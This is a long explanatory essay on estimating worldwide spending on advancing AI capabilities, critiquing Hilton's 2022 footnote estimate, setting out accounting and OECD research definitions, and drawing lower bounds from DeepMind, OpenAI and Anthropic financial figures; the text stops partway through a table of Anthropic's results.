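# Estimating global spending on advancing AI capabilities

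## The 2022 estimate and the accounting terms behind it

Capabilities spending is the money spent in a given year on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more. Most of it pays for researchers and the computing they use to run experiments and train new models. The spenders include specialised developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, large technology companies such as Google, and, on a smaller scale, universities and governments. Nobody publishes the world total, because many developers are private companies that disclose little, and the big listed ones report their AI research in accounts that also cover search engines, phones or cloud services.

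Estimates of global spending on advancing AI capabilities have to rely on partial evidence. One developer's accounts can provide a lower bound. Dividing that developer's budget by a guess at its share of the industry gives a central estimate, and the whole AI sector's sales can serve as an upper bound. People who worry about the risks of AI want the estimate mainly to compare it with the much smaller amount spent on making AI safe.

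### Hilton's footnote

The best-known estimate is in a footnote by Benjamin Hilton (2022) in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an introductory article for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. Hilton first warns that data are scarce and that it is unclear what should count, such as advances in hardware or data collection, then gives his estimate in a few lines.

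The estimate starts from DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. DeepMind reported expenses of around £1 billion for 2020 in its annual report. Hilton expected most of that money to advance capabilities "in some sense", since the laboratory's main goal was to build powerful, general AI systems. Hilton also noted that some of it paid for safety work.

Hilton then guesses that DeepMind made up about 10% of the world's capabilities spending. Hilton's one-sentence justification is that there are many AI companies in the United States and China is making a large effort of its own. Dividing £1 billion by 0.10 gives £10 billion. Hilton does not say why the share should be 10% rather than 5% (which would give £20 billion) or 20% (£5 billion).

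Hilton used the AI sector's total revenue in 2021, around $340 billion, as the upper bound, presumably on the assumption that an industry's research budget will not exceed its sales. The footnote gives a final range of $1 billion to $340 billion a year.

The final range does not use the £10 billion central guess. Its lower bound counts only DeepMind's spending, so it is very safe but not very informative. It also treats £1 billion as $1 billion. At 2020's average exchange rate of about $1.28 to the pound, the lower bound should be about $1.3 billion and the central guess about $13 billion. The lower bound is also for 2020, while the upper bound is for 2021. These problems matter little compared with the width of the range.

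### How wide the range is, and where its middle lies

The top of Hilton's range is 340 times the bottom, or about two and a half orders of magnitude higher.

The arithmetic midpoint of the range is $170.5 billion. It is a poor summary because it is about half the ceiling but about 170 times the floor, and it hardly responds to new evidence about the floor. Raising the floor from $1 billion to $10 billion would increase the midpoint only to $175 billion.

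The geometric midpoint does better. It is the square root of the product of the two ends:

√($1 billion × $340 billion) ≈ $18.4 billion

The floor and the ceiling each differ from that figure by a factor of 18.4. Raising the floor to $10 billion would raise the figure to about $58 billion, so it depends on the floor as well as the ceiling.

The geometric midpoint is preferable here because Hilton's central figure comes from dividing by an assumed share, so an error in the share multiplies the result. Assuming a share twice too high or twice too low is the same size of error in proportional terms, though the first changes the result by £5 billion and the second by £10 billion. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance, the two errors are equally long and the geometric midpoint is the middle of the range.

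Hilton's central guess, about $13 billion after conversion, is fairly close to $18 billion. This is weak confirmation at best, because the floor and the central guess both come from the same DeepMind figure.

The $18 billion figure is the geometric midpoint of Hilton's range, and is mainly useful for comparing that range with others. It is also not the expected value. Even if the range were a 90% confidence interval and the uncertainty were lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve, $18 billion would be the median. The mean would be about $89 billion, because the few very high possibilities pull the average up. But Hilton never offered the range as a confidence interval. One end is the budget of a single laboratory and the other is the sales of an entire sector, so there is no reason to think the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below the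 midpoint.

### What the estimate was for

80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by how large, solvable, and neglected they are. Hilton's footnote supports the assessment of neglect. In the main text, Hilton wrote that around $50 million went into reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while "billions" went into advancing capabilities. A range spanning a factor of 340 is precise enough to show neglect, as long as even its low end is far larger than the safety budget.

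Hilton argued that it does, because even $1 billion would be "around 100 times" the amount spent on reducing risks. The arithmetic is wrong, since $1 billion is 20 times $50 million. A ratio of 100 would require safety spending of $10 million.

The stray 100 has two plausible sources, though both are guesses. One is *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. It put that year's spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funders last updated in January 2025. The low end of Ord's range gives exactly 100, and the high end matches Hilton's $50 million. The other is an older 80,000 Hours text, from which the phrase may be left over. That text said "over 100 times as much" money was going into developing AI, as quoted in Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective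 Altruism Cause Area*, and its safety figure was $9 million.

Hilton's point holds despite the slip. If safety spending is $50 million, capabilities spending is 20 times as large at the floor of the range, about 260 times at the central guess of £10 billion, about 370 times at the geometric midpoint and 6,800 times at the ceiling. Most people would still consider a field neglected if it got a twentieth as much money. But these ratios differ widely, and only the lowest follows from a budget that a company reported.

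### Safety spending since then

The safety spending in the comparison has changed a great deal. The best recent count is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's grant-makers from Manifund, a platform that also funds safety projects. As of 1 November 2026, its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounts for more than half of each total, with $409 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026.

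These totals cover grants for AI safety, including research, policy work and training for newcomers. They exclude government spending and what developers spend on their own safety teams. Some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another.

The 2025 total is fairly reliable. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for that year, $351 million, but it covers a different category, consisting of technical safety, security and field-building. Using that figure would lower the total to about $508 million. The 2026 total is less certain because it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of its grantees in this area, and $200 million from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, a target that Manifund took from a hiring page no longer online. The largest item seems reliable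 enough, though, since Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Real safety spending is higher than the grant totals, which omit company teams and government spending, but nobody has established by how much. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives only one estimate for company teams, $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller Conjecture together. That estimate multiplies guessed team sizes by roughly twice the typical salary and dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees, so it is surely far too low now. The US government body that tests AI models runs on about $15 million a year, and Britain spends something like 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy, according to 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*. The British economy is roughly an eighth the size of the American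 one, which implies British spending of near $100 million a year.

Taken as grants only, $566 million is about eleven times Hilton's figure for 2020. The expected total for safety spending in 2026 exceeds $1 billion, the bottom of Hilton's range for capabilities spending. A comparison that still used that floor would now imply that the world spends less on advancing AI than on making it safe, which is absurd and shows how quickly the capabilities figure became outdated.

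80,000 Hours has not updated the 2022 estimate. *Risks From power-seeking AI Systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) replaced Hilton's article in July 2025, and *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced the change that October. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, argues that the problem is neglected based on the number of people working on it instead of the money spent. It counts about 300 people working on catastrophic AI risks in 2022, 1,100 in a 2025 analysis, and, by the organisation's own estimate, a few thousand now. 80,000 Hours' broader overview, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, also argues from headcounts. Neither argument includes a new figure for capabilities spending.

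### Reading a developer's accounts

A better estimate has to start, as Hilton's did, from what companies report, and a company's accounts contain several different numbers that a reader could call "spending". A small invented developer, Larkspur, shows how they differ. Larkspur sells access to a chatbot. On 1 January 2025 it buys $80 million of chips, which it uses only for research and expects to last four years. Its accounts for 2025 look like this:

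| Line | $ million | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | What customers paid for the year's service |
| Cost of revenue | 40 | Mostly the computing that answers users |
| Research and development expense | 120 | Research staff (40), rented computing for experiments and training (60), depreciation of the research chips (20) |
| Sales and administration | 30 | Marketing, lawyers, office rent |
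| Operating loss | 90 | Revenue minus the three costs above |

*Revenue* is what Larkspur earned from sales. Money from investors is not revenue, but it is why Larkspur can spend more on research than it earns from sales. *Cost of revenue* is the cost of delivering what it sold. If nobody used the chatbot, most of that $40 million cost would disappear, but research spending would stay the same.

*Research and development expense* is the year's cost of creating new knowledge and products, and is the accounting line closest to capabilities spending. It is much less than total expenses, which are $190 million for Larkspur. Hilton's £1 billion figure for DeepMind was for expenses.

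The table does not show the $80 million for the chips as a single amount. That sum is *capital expenditure*, money spent on assets that last several years, and companies report it separately. Accountants spread the price over the chips' working life, here $20 million a year for four years, and each year's portion is *depreciation*. Depreciation is categorized by how the asset is used, so if Larkspur had bought the chips to answer users, the $20 million would be part of cost of revenue.

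There are therefore two valid figures for Larkspur's research spending in 2025. The accounts show $120 million, but the company spent $180 million in cash, with $100 million going to staff and rented computing and $80 million to chips. In 2026, if nothing else changes and Larkspur buys no more chips, the accounts will again show $120 million, but cash spending will fall to $100 million. Over the four years, both methods total $480 million. As long as an industry's chip purchases grow each year, its cash figure will exceed its accounts figure.

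Adding research expense of $120 million to capital expenditure of $80 million gives $200 million, but that total counts $20 million of chips twice, once as a purchase and once as depreciation. The same error is easy to make in a global estimate, by adding one company's research expense to another company's purchases of the chips that the first company rents.

The last distinction is between an *annual total* and a *run rate*. Suppose Larkspur's monthly sales climbed steadily from $2.7 million in January to $14 million in December. The annual total is the sum of the twelve months, about $100 million. The run rate, or annualised revenue, is the latest month times twelve, which is $168 million. Both are correct, but the run rate shows what Larkspur would sell in a year if every month matched December. Costs work the same way. If Larkspur began renting a computing cluster in October for $8 million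 a month, the December run rate for that cost is $96 million a year, but the 2025 accounts show $24 million. Fast-growing companies like to announce run rates, and comparing one company's run rate with another's annual total can introduce an error of half or more, on top of any error from guessing industry shares.

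## Which spending counts as advancing AI capabilities

Larkspur's accounts show what the company paid for, but not which payments made AI more capable. Hilton left that question open in the 2022 estimate, including whether to count broader improvements to research or even economic growth that might raise later investment. The decision to include data centres changes a total far more than an error in converting pounds to dollars.

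### Purpose, effect and counterfactual

There are three reasonable tests for whether a payment counts. The *purpose* test includes a payment if the payer meant it to make AI more capable. The *effect* test includes it if AI became more capable as a result. The *counterfactual* test includes it if capabilities would have grown more slowly without it.

Suppose Larkspur spends $10 million between January and March looking for a cheaper way to train its chatbot. It finds one, and the version it releases in April writes better code. In May a rival publishes the same method, which it discovered the previous autumn. The $10 million passes the purpose test. It passes the effect test if the test is whether Larkspur's own chatbot improved, but not if it is whether the world's best AI did, because the rival already had the method. It only just passes the counterfactual test, because Larkspur could have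 had the method for free in May.

The counterfactual test is the most useful one for deciding whether to fund or oppose a particular project. But it works badly for a world total, because the contributions of individual developers don't sum to their combined contribution. If five developers each spend $10 million on a discovery that any of them would have made alone, removing one developer changes nothing, so each developer's spending contributes zero. The five contributions then sum to zero, even though removing all $50 million of spending would prevent the discovery.

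Nobody can apply the effect test until years after the money is spent. The test also excludes failed experiments, although researchers need them to learn what doesn't work.

The purpose test suits a spending total best because budgets record roughly what money was for and can be added together. Its weakness is that companies have mixed purposes and describe them loosely. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That covers training models, making them safe and keeping the service running.

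The test works better on activities than on whole companies. Hilton applied it to the whole of DeepMind, which was a fair shortcut for a research laboratory in 2020. Doing the same for OpenAI now would be misleading, because much of its spending goes on answering ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users.

### How statisticians define research

Governments have had a similar problem for decades, because they want to know how much their economies spend on research. Most of them use the definition in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the statistical handbook of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. It defines research and development as creative and systematic work that people undertake "in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new uses for existing knowledge. The words "in order to" make this a purpose test.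 An activity must also meet five criteria:

- **Novel:** it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
- **Creative:** it rests on original ideas, so routine changes to a product don't qualify.
- **Uncertain:** nobody can say at the start exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- **Systematic:** the organisation plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
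- **Transferable or reproducible:** other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if a company keeps them secret.

Work that meets the criteria counts even if its results are negative. The definition covers basic research, applied research and experimental development. Experimental development means using existing knowledge to make new or better products while also learning something new.

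The OECD's definition of research is both broader and narrower than "advancing capabilities". It covers any new knowledge, including knowledge about how to make AI safer or cheaper, but its novelty criterion excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering. A developer that trains its model on the answers of a stronger rival model may close most of the gap between them without doing anything the OECD would call research. That spending matters a great deal to someone worried about how many companies have powerful AI.

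Scale causes another mismatch, because a developer can make a model more capable by repeating a known method with ten times the computing power. The manual has no specific rule for a final training run, the run that produces a released model, but two of its older examples are relevant. Building and testing a prototype counts as research until the tests succeed, while making further copies does not. For an expensive first plant, such as the first in a new line of nuclear power stations, which will also supply electricity, only the extra cost of the experimental features counts. A final training run is closer to a prototype, since the developer pays for it before anyone uses the model and cannot be sure how good the model will be. Whichever example fits better, a capabilities total should include the run's whole cost, because the model gains most of its abilities at this step.

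The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft for public comment, goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. The OECD later published a final version as a companion to the manual. The draft's treatment of each stage is below, next to the result of the purpose test.

| Stage | Is it research, according to the OECD draft? | Does it advance capabilities? |
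|---|---|---|
| Planning | Technical planning is; legal work is not | Same answer |
| Collecting and labelling data | Only as an integral and exclusive part of a research project | Yes, if the developer does it to improve a model |
| Designing and training the model | Usually experimental development at best | Yes, even with known methods |
| Evaluating the model | Depends on the uncertainty it resolves | Partly, since some tests only look for dangers |
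| Deployment | Only if technical uncertainty remains | Mostly no |
| Monitoring and maintenance | Presumably not, unless the whole cycle starts again | Mostly no, though small updates add up |

### How companies book research

US companies follow topic 730 of the Accounting Standards Codification, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board maintains. It requires them to disclose the total research and development cost they charge to expense each year, including work on software for sale. They generally expense these costs in the year they incur them. Equipment is the main exception. If a company can use its research chips for something else later, it records them as an asset and counts only the depreciation as research expense. Separate rules also treat some late-stage software costs as assets.

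The OECD considers the American guidance on what to count as research "highly comparable" to its own. The American guidance excludes routine, ongoing efforts to refine an existing product, which describes much of the work on a chatbot between major releases. How much of that work a developer books as research is partly a matter of judgement.

Britain, the European Union and many other countries use International Accounting Standard 38, which treats research separately from development. Companies record research as an expense immediately, as in the United States. But they must record development as an asset once they can show that the product is technically feasible and will probably pay off, that they intend to finish it and have the resources to do so, that they can use or sell it, and that they can measure its cost reliably. Suppose Larkspur spent $30 million of its $120 million on finishing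 a model that met all these conditions. Under the international rule, it would report a research expense of $90 million for the year and expense the other $30 million in instalments over later years. Under the American rule, the figure could remain $120 million for the same work.

The statistical and accounting definitions also treat chips differently. The Frascati approach counts the full price of research equipment in the year of purchase and ignores depreciation, so it would put Larkspur's 2025 research at $180 million, the cash figure. Official surveys and company accounts can therefore give different figures for the same company without either containing an error.

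Some companies don't report research spending separately. Amazon told the US financial regulator that separating its research costs from its other technology costs would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with how it innovates, according to the OECD. Anthropic reports much of its spending under "compute and infrastructure", which came to $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. The profile notes that this figure covers more than serving customers, but the figure alone doesn't show how much went on research.

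### Chips and data

Developers could not have trained today's models on chips from 2015, so chip design easily passes the effect and counterfactual tests. Its purpose is more mixed, since the same chips also run weather forecasts and the AI models that answer users' questions.

The better reason to leave chip companies' research out of a research total is that much of it is already counted. Nvidia recovers its design costs through the price of its chips, and developers pay that price when they buy or rent computing. Adding Nvidia's research budget to developers' computing costs would count the design work twice. Adding manufacturing costs would also count them twice, and the official rules all treat manufacturing as production rather than research. In a total that includes investment in chips, the purchase price already covers both design and manufacturing.

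Some developers also design chips. Anthropic has a 15-person chip design team, according to a November 2026 report in The Information cited by Sacra. A team that small can stay in the developer's research budget without distorting the estimate. Google is a harder case because it has designed AI chips for over a decade and uses many of them itself, so sale prices don't reflect the full cost of designing them.

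Spending on data is easier to classify. If a developer pays chemists to write worked solutions for a model to learn from, the payment is as much a part of building the model as spending on computing is. The OECD counts data collection as research only when it is an integral part of a research project, which collecting training data nearly always is. Stored customer conversations are less clear, because the developer needs them to run its service and may also train on them later. A sensible estimate would count only the extra cost of using them for training, such as filtering and labelling, and exclude storage that the service needs anyway.

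Data-labelling companies create another risk of double counting, because their sales are the developers' costs. The OECD's draft on software has a usable rule for this kind of outsourcing. If the supplier's work is not itself research but is necessary for the customer's research project, only the customer counts the cost.

### Safety research that makes models more useful

The best-known example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the method because nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. It also made language models useful enough to sell as products. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with this training and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of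 the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Money spent on the method for safety reasons counts as safety spending if we classify it by purpose, but as capabilities spending if we classify it by effect, because the method made models much more useful.

People disagree about how far this extends to other safety work. In the comments on Hilton's article, a reader called Sjlver argued that interpretability and robustness research also speed up AI, because they make companies more confident about using it and so lead them to deploy more of it sooner. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and robustness research tries to keep models reliable in unfamiliar situations. Hilton replied that it was hard to believe a world without this work would be less risky overall.

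That reply is about whether safety research is worth doing, and it could be right even if the research also advances capabilities. Sjlver also pointed out that AI companies would probably pay for interpretability and robustness anyway, because both improve the product. I think this is a good reason to count developers' own work on them as capabilities spending. It also means outside grants for the same work speed up AI less than they first appear to.

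Company accounts rarely separate safety research from other research, so estimates of capabilities spending usually have to include it. This makes the total somewhat too high. If safety research took as much as a tenth of a developer's research budget, removing it would lower that developer's figure by a tenth, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Comparisons between capabilities and safety spending need more care, because the same salaries could be counted in both.

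### Product engineering and AI agents

A developer's engineers also build payment pages, phone apps and tools for corporate customers. The OECD doesn't count most of this work as research. It excludes, for example, adding features to existing programs and building websites with existing tools. But some product work changes what AI can do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, lets a model read a company's files, edit them, run commands and test the result. The same model in a plain chat window could only suggest the changes. Spending on software that gives a model new abilities should count, but spending on payment pages should not. Companies usually report both kinds of work together as research expense, so a total based on that figure will include some ordinary product work.

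AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, raise a newer problem because developers now use them for research. Anthropic has said its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the trade magazine R&D World. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share filing, describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI.

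The Frascati definition of research poorly fits work done by AI agents. The manual holds that creativity requires human input and that every research project needs a human researcher. The OECD draft adds that automation may make parts of machine-learning work routine, which would put their status as research in doubt. Under a strict reading of these rules, official research spending could fall while developers spend more on improving their models. That reading makes no sense for a total of capabilities spending, though one could defend it for statistics about the scientific workforce. An agent's computing should count whenever a person's salary for the same work would, which includes designing an experiment but excludes fixing a payment page.

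Inference compute, the computing that runs a trained model, used to go mostly to users, so counting training as research and inference as service was a convenient shortcut. Agents make that shortcut less accurate, because a developer whose agents run experiments is using inference compute for research. Estimates should therefore classify compute by what it was used for.

The estimate should count computing that a company uses itself at what it cost the company, rather than at the price customers would pay. If Larkspur's agents use computing that costs it $4 million but would sell to customers for $10 million, its accounts will show $4 million, and that is the figure to use. Nobody paid the other $6 million, which is income that Larkspur gave up.

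### Recommender systems and scientific models

A recommender system chooses which video, post or advert to show a person next. Large internet companies build these systems with machine learning, often on the same kinds of chips as chatbots, and some of that work is useful for other AI research. For example, Meta, which makes its money from adverts, created PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers use to build their models. But a system that gets better at choosing adverts doesn't become able to do other tasks, so spending on it belongs in a total for all AI research and not in one for increasingly general systems.

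AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, is also narrow, since it cannot write an email or plan a task. But its achievement was much more striking. It gave biologists a fast answer to a problem they had worked on for decades, so it is odd to say that it did not advance AI capabilities. DeepMind was working on the second version in 2020, so Hilton's £1 billion already includes some of its cost.

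### Serving customers and economic growth

The cost of serving customers should not count as capabilities spending, even though sales help fund the next model and customers' conversations can help train it. When a developer spends sales revenue on research, that spending already appears in its research expense. Adding the cost of earning the revenue would make a developer with many users appear to spend more on advancing capabilities than one that gets the same research budget from investors.

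The manual counts a pilot plant, a small factory that tests a new process, as research while its main purpose is to gather experience and data, even if the company sells what the plant makes. It stops counting once it becomes a normal commercial plant. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview when it launched in November 2022, and under this rule the cost of running it could reasonably have counted at first. ChatGPT is now a commercial service, so only the extra work of turning its data into training material still belongs in the total. Measuring the split between research and service is a separate, large problem.

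Spending that advances AI only through economic growth is the easiest to exclude. A richer world invests more in AI, so roads and schools could count if the definition included everything that indirectly speeds up AI. The total would then include a large part of the world's annual output, which is over $100 trillion, and would no longer be useful as an estimate of AI spending. General improvements to science should be excluded for the same reason. Better microscopes may eventually speed up AI, but people buy them for other purposes.

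### Which capabilities matter

So far "capabilities" has meant anything AI can do, but whether all of those capabilities matter depends on who is asking.

Hilton's article is mainly concerned with AI systems that can plan and understand their own strategic position, and that might seek power. The first question in the footnote is which research advances "dangerous capabilities", and a better advert-ranking system is close to irrelevant to that. An economist measuring the industry would want a broader count that included recommender systems, medical imaging and fraud detection, because they all use researchers and produce value.

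Developers do not have a separate budget for dangerous capabilities. A training run that makes a general-purpose model better at programming can also make it better at finding security holes. The practical solution is to count spending by the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. This includes a lot of harmless work, such as improving translation. It also misses specialised models that could be dangerous, for example in biology, where a modest budget might matter more than its size suggests.

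It also misses developers behind the frontier. Someone who mainly fears the first system too powerful to control may accept that omission, since such a system will probably come from a leader. Someone more worried about terrorists or hostile governments getting powerful AI should not accept it, because a developer that is a year behind but gives its models away may add more to that danger than a leader does.

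### The narrow, middle and broad definitions

No single total can serve all these purposes, but three cover most of them.

| Definition | What it includes | Where the hard cases fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Research and development at frontier developers | Includes their safety research, data work and research by AI agents |
| **Middle** | All research and development on AI, public and private | Adds other developers, universities, governments, recommender systems and scientific models |
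| **Broad** | The middle total plus investment in the chips and data centres that make it possible | Adds chip design and manufacture through the purchase price |

All three definitions exclude general economic growth and the running costs of serving customers. At Google, for example, the narrow definition covers only work on general-purpose models, so research on YouTube's recommendations falls under the middle one. Product engineering should count only where it gives AI new abilities, but any figure based on research expense will include other product engineering too.

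The narrow definition is best suited to concerns about the most powerful systems, and the middle one is best suited to measuring AI research as an activity. The broad definition shows how much money the world is committing to AI progress, including spending on equipment that will last for years.

The broad total must not count rented equipment twice, and the sums involved are large. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter study by capefearadvisors, cites Anthropic's cloud agreement with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year.

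Suppose Larkspur is the world's only AI developer, and the company renting computing to it spends $150 million on chips and buildings in 2025. The narrow and middle totals are both $120 million, including $60 million of rent and $20 million of depreciation. These are largely payments for equipment, so the broad total excludes them to avoid counting equipment twice. It adds the remaining $40 million, which pays for staff, to Larkspur's own $80 million of chips and the other company's $150 million, giving $270 million. Without the correction, it would be $350 million. The corrected total is slightly too low, because rent also pays for electricity and technicians.

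The broad total also includes equipment that will be used much of the time to answer users' requests. Owners can switch many chips between research and serving users as demand changes, so the purchase price alone can't be used to predict how much will be spent on each.

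## One developer's accounts as a lower bound

The floor of Hilton's range depends on a short argument with three premises:

1. The world spends at least as much on advancing AI capabilities as any single developer does.
2. A developer's accounts record what it spends.
3. Most of that spending advances capabilities.

Premise 1 is true by arithmetic, because everyone else's spending can't be negative, so adding it to one developer's budget never lowers the total. The argument doesn't depend on a guess about the size of the industry, which makes a lower bound much easier to defend than a central estimate. It also works for any developer, so an estimate can use whichever company has the highest reliable figure.

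Errors in a developer's accounts can invalidate the lower bound only if they overstate its spending on AI capabilities. If the accounts leave out half the developer's computing, the bound is lower than it could have been but still true. If they include money that nobody spent, or money spent on adverts, the figure may be too high to be a lower bound.

The word "most" is also imprecise. If most of a $10 billion budget advances capabilities, the amount that does so could be only a little over $5 billion. An accounting line that covers research alone is a safer starting point, if the company reports one.

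Hilton used only DeepMind's accounts. Figures are now available for OpenAI and Anthropic as well.

### DeepMind's British accounts

The company in Hilton's footnote, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is a British subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other Alphabet companies pay it to do research, and those payments make up its turnover (revenue). Turnover rose from £1,081 million in 2022 to £1,527 million in 2023, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024). The following year's edition shows a fall to £1,325 million in 2024.

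| £ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 1,527 | 1,325 |
| Administration expenses | 1,391 | 1,114 |
| Staff costs, within those expenses | 826 | 1,012 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 564 | 102 |

The lower bound comes from DeepMind's expenses, which were about $1.7 billion in 2023 and $1.4 billion in 2024, at each year's average exchange rate. Turnover would overstate the spending because DeepMind charges its sister companies more than its costs, and Alphabet pays the difference to itself. In 2024 this difference was an operating profit of £217 million.

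DeepMind's spending easily meets the test of purpose. The company has no outside customers to serve and no chatbot to advertise, so nearly all its costs support research. Some of that research is on safety or biology, which is consistent with Hilton's "most". The directors also state that no development costs currently qualify as an asset under International Accounting Standard 38, so none of the year's research cost was recorded as an asset instead of an expense.

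These accounts are a poor guide to what Google spends on AI researchers in California. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team, to form the laboratory that now builds its Gemini models, but the directors state that this had no impact on the British company's operations. The company also has no branches outside the United Kingdom.

Even the London researchers formally work for other Alphabet companies. Those companies pass the cost on to DeepMind through *recharges*, which are bills between companies in the same group. Recharges for staff and related costs came to £1,012 million in 2024, or 91% of DeepMind's expenses.

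DeepMind's accounts show very little sign of computing. At the end of 2024 the company's tangible assets were worth £176,000, all furniture and fittings. It bought 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 840 kilowatts. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so the company's entire energy use would run about 600 of them. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so DeepMind's research clearly runs in data centres that belong to other parts of Alphabet or to outside suppliers.

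Alphabet could still bill the British company for using them, and in 2023 it may have done so. Non-staff costs were £564 million that year, then fell to £102 million in 2024. The directors attribute the fall in total expenses to "a reduction in recharges from group undertakings" but don't say what those recharges had paid for. My best guess is computing, because few other things at a research company cost hundreds of millions of pounds. If that is right, the 2024 accounts leave out almost all of DeepMind's computing costs.

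A subsidiary's turnover can fall while spending on its research grows. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has a British subsidiary whose researchers cost £10 million in 2025, and bills it another £6 million for computing. If the subsidiary earns a 10% markup on these costs, its turnover is £17.6 million. In 2026 the researchers cost £12 million, but Larkspur stops billing the subsidiary for computing and pays £15 million for it in America instead. The subsidiary's turnover falls by a quarter, to £13.2 million, while spending on the same research rises from £16 million to £27 million.

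The drop in DeepMind's turnover is therefore not evidence that Google's AI effort shrank in 2024. Staff costs rose by 22%, which suggests that it grew.

DeepMind's accounts give a valid lower bound, but not a useful one. Its expenses were about £1 billion in 2020 and £1.1 billion in 2024, so updating Hilton's lower bound from the same source would suggest that spending had barely changed in the four years when chatbots became a large industry. The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, and they will omit the same spending unless Alphabet has changed what it bills to London.

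### OpenAI's leaked accounts

OpenAI is a private company and doesn't publish its accounts. The best figures come from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Zitron saw audited financial documents and says the Financial Times independently verified them. Zitron is a fierce critic of the AI industry's finances, but the article mostly lists the numbers.

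| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 2.7 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 2.4 |

Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, repeated the totals for Fortune but was inclined to reserve judgement because they were leaked. That caution is fair, but the four cost lines add up to the totals in both years, and revenue minus costs matches the operating losses to within rounding. Together with the newspaper's check, this consistency makes a serious error in the main lines unlikely.

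The research line in OpenAI's accounts is the right one to use, because the $34 billion total for 2025 includes $13.2 billion (39%) spent on delivering its service and on sales and marketing. Research made up most of OpenAI's costs, at 63% in 2024 and 56% in 2025, but using the total would still overstate 2025 research spending by 77%.

Even the research line includes some items that a strict reader might remove, such as pay in shares. American accounting rules require a company to treat the value of the shares it gives employees as an expense, although it pays no cash. I would count share pay as spending, because researchers accept it in place of salary and the other shareholders bear the cost by owning less of the company. Zitron's figures don't show how large this expense is. The line probably also includes safety research and some ordinary product engineering.

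The documents contain a stricter figure that avoids most of these doubts. OpenAI rents much of its computing from Microsoft, and the documents split Microsoft's charges for 2025 by purpose:

- $10.59 billion for research and development
- $6.05 billion for cost of revenue
- $0.53 billion for sales and marketing
- $0.04 billion for general administration

These add up to $17.2 billion, about half of OpenAI's total spending. Zitron thinks the research charge most likely refers to training models. It presumably covers experiments as well as final training runs, since both are research. Because the charge is one supplier's bill, it excludes OpenAI's salaries and share awards, as well as computing from other suppliers. The $10.59 billion is therefore a very conservative estimate of what OpenAI spent on advancing capabilities in 2025.

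OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year. This affects when OpenAI pays, but not which year the cost belongs to.

OpenAI's spending has risen a lot since then. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. These figures imply quarterly costs of about $21 billion, more than 60% of the total for 2025. Adjusted losses usually exclude stock-based pay, so the full cost was probably higher. The report doesn't separate out research spending, so the $21 billion can't serve as a lower bound on capabilities spending.

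### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic became much easier to study on 26 October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus covered results up to June, and a first amendment on 2 November added July to September (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The 2026 figures are unaudited.

| $ billion | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
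|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Other operating costs, by subtraction | 5.32 | 8.03 | 7.66 |
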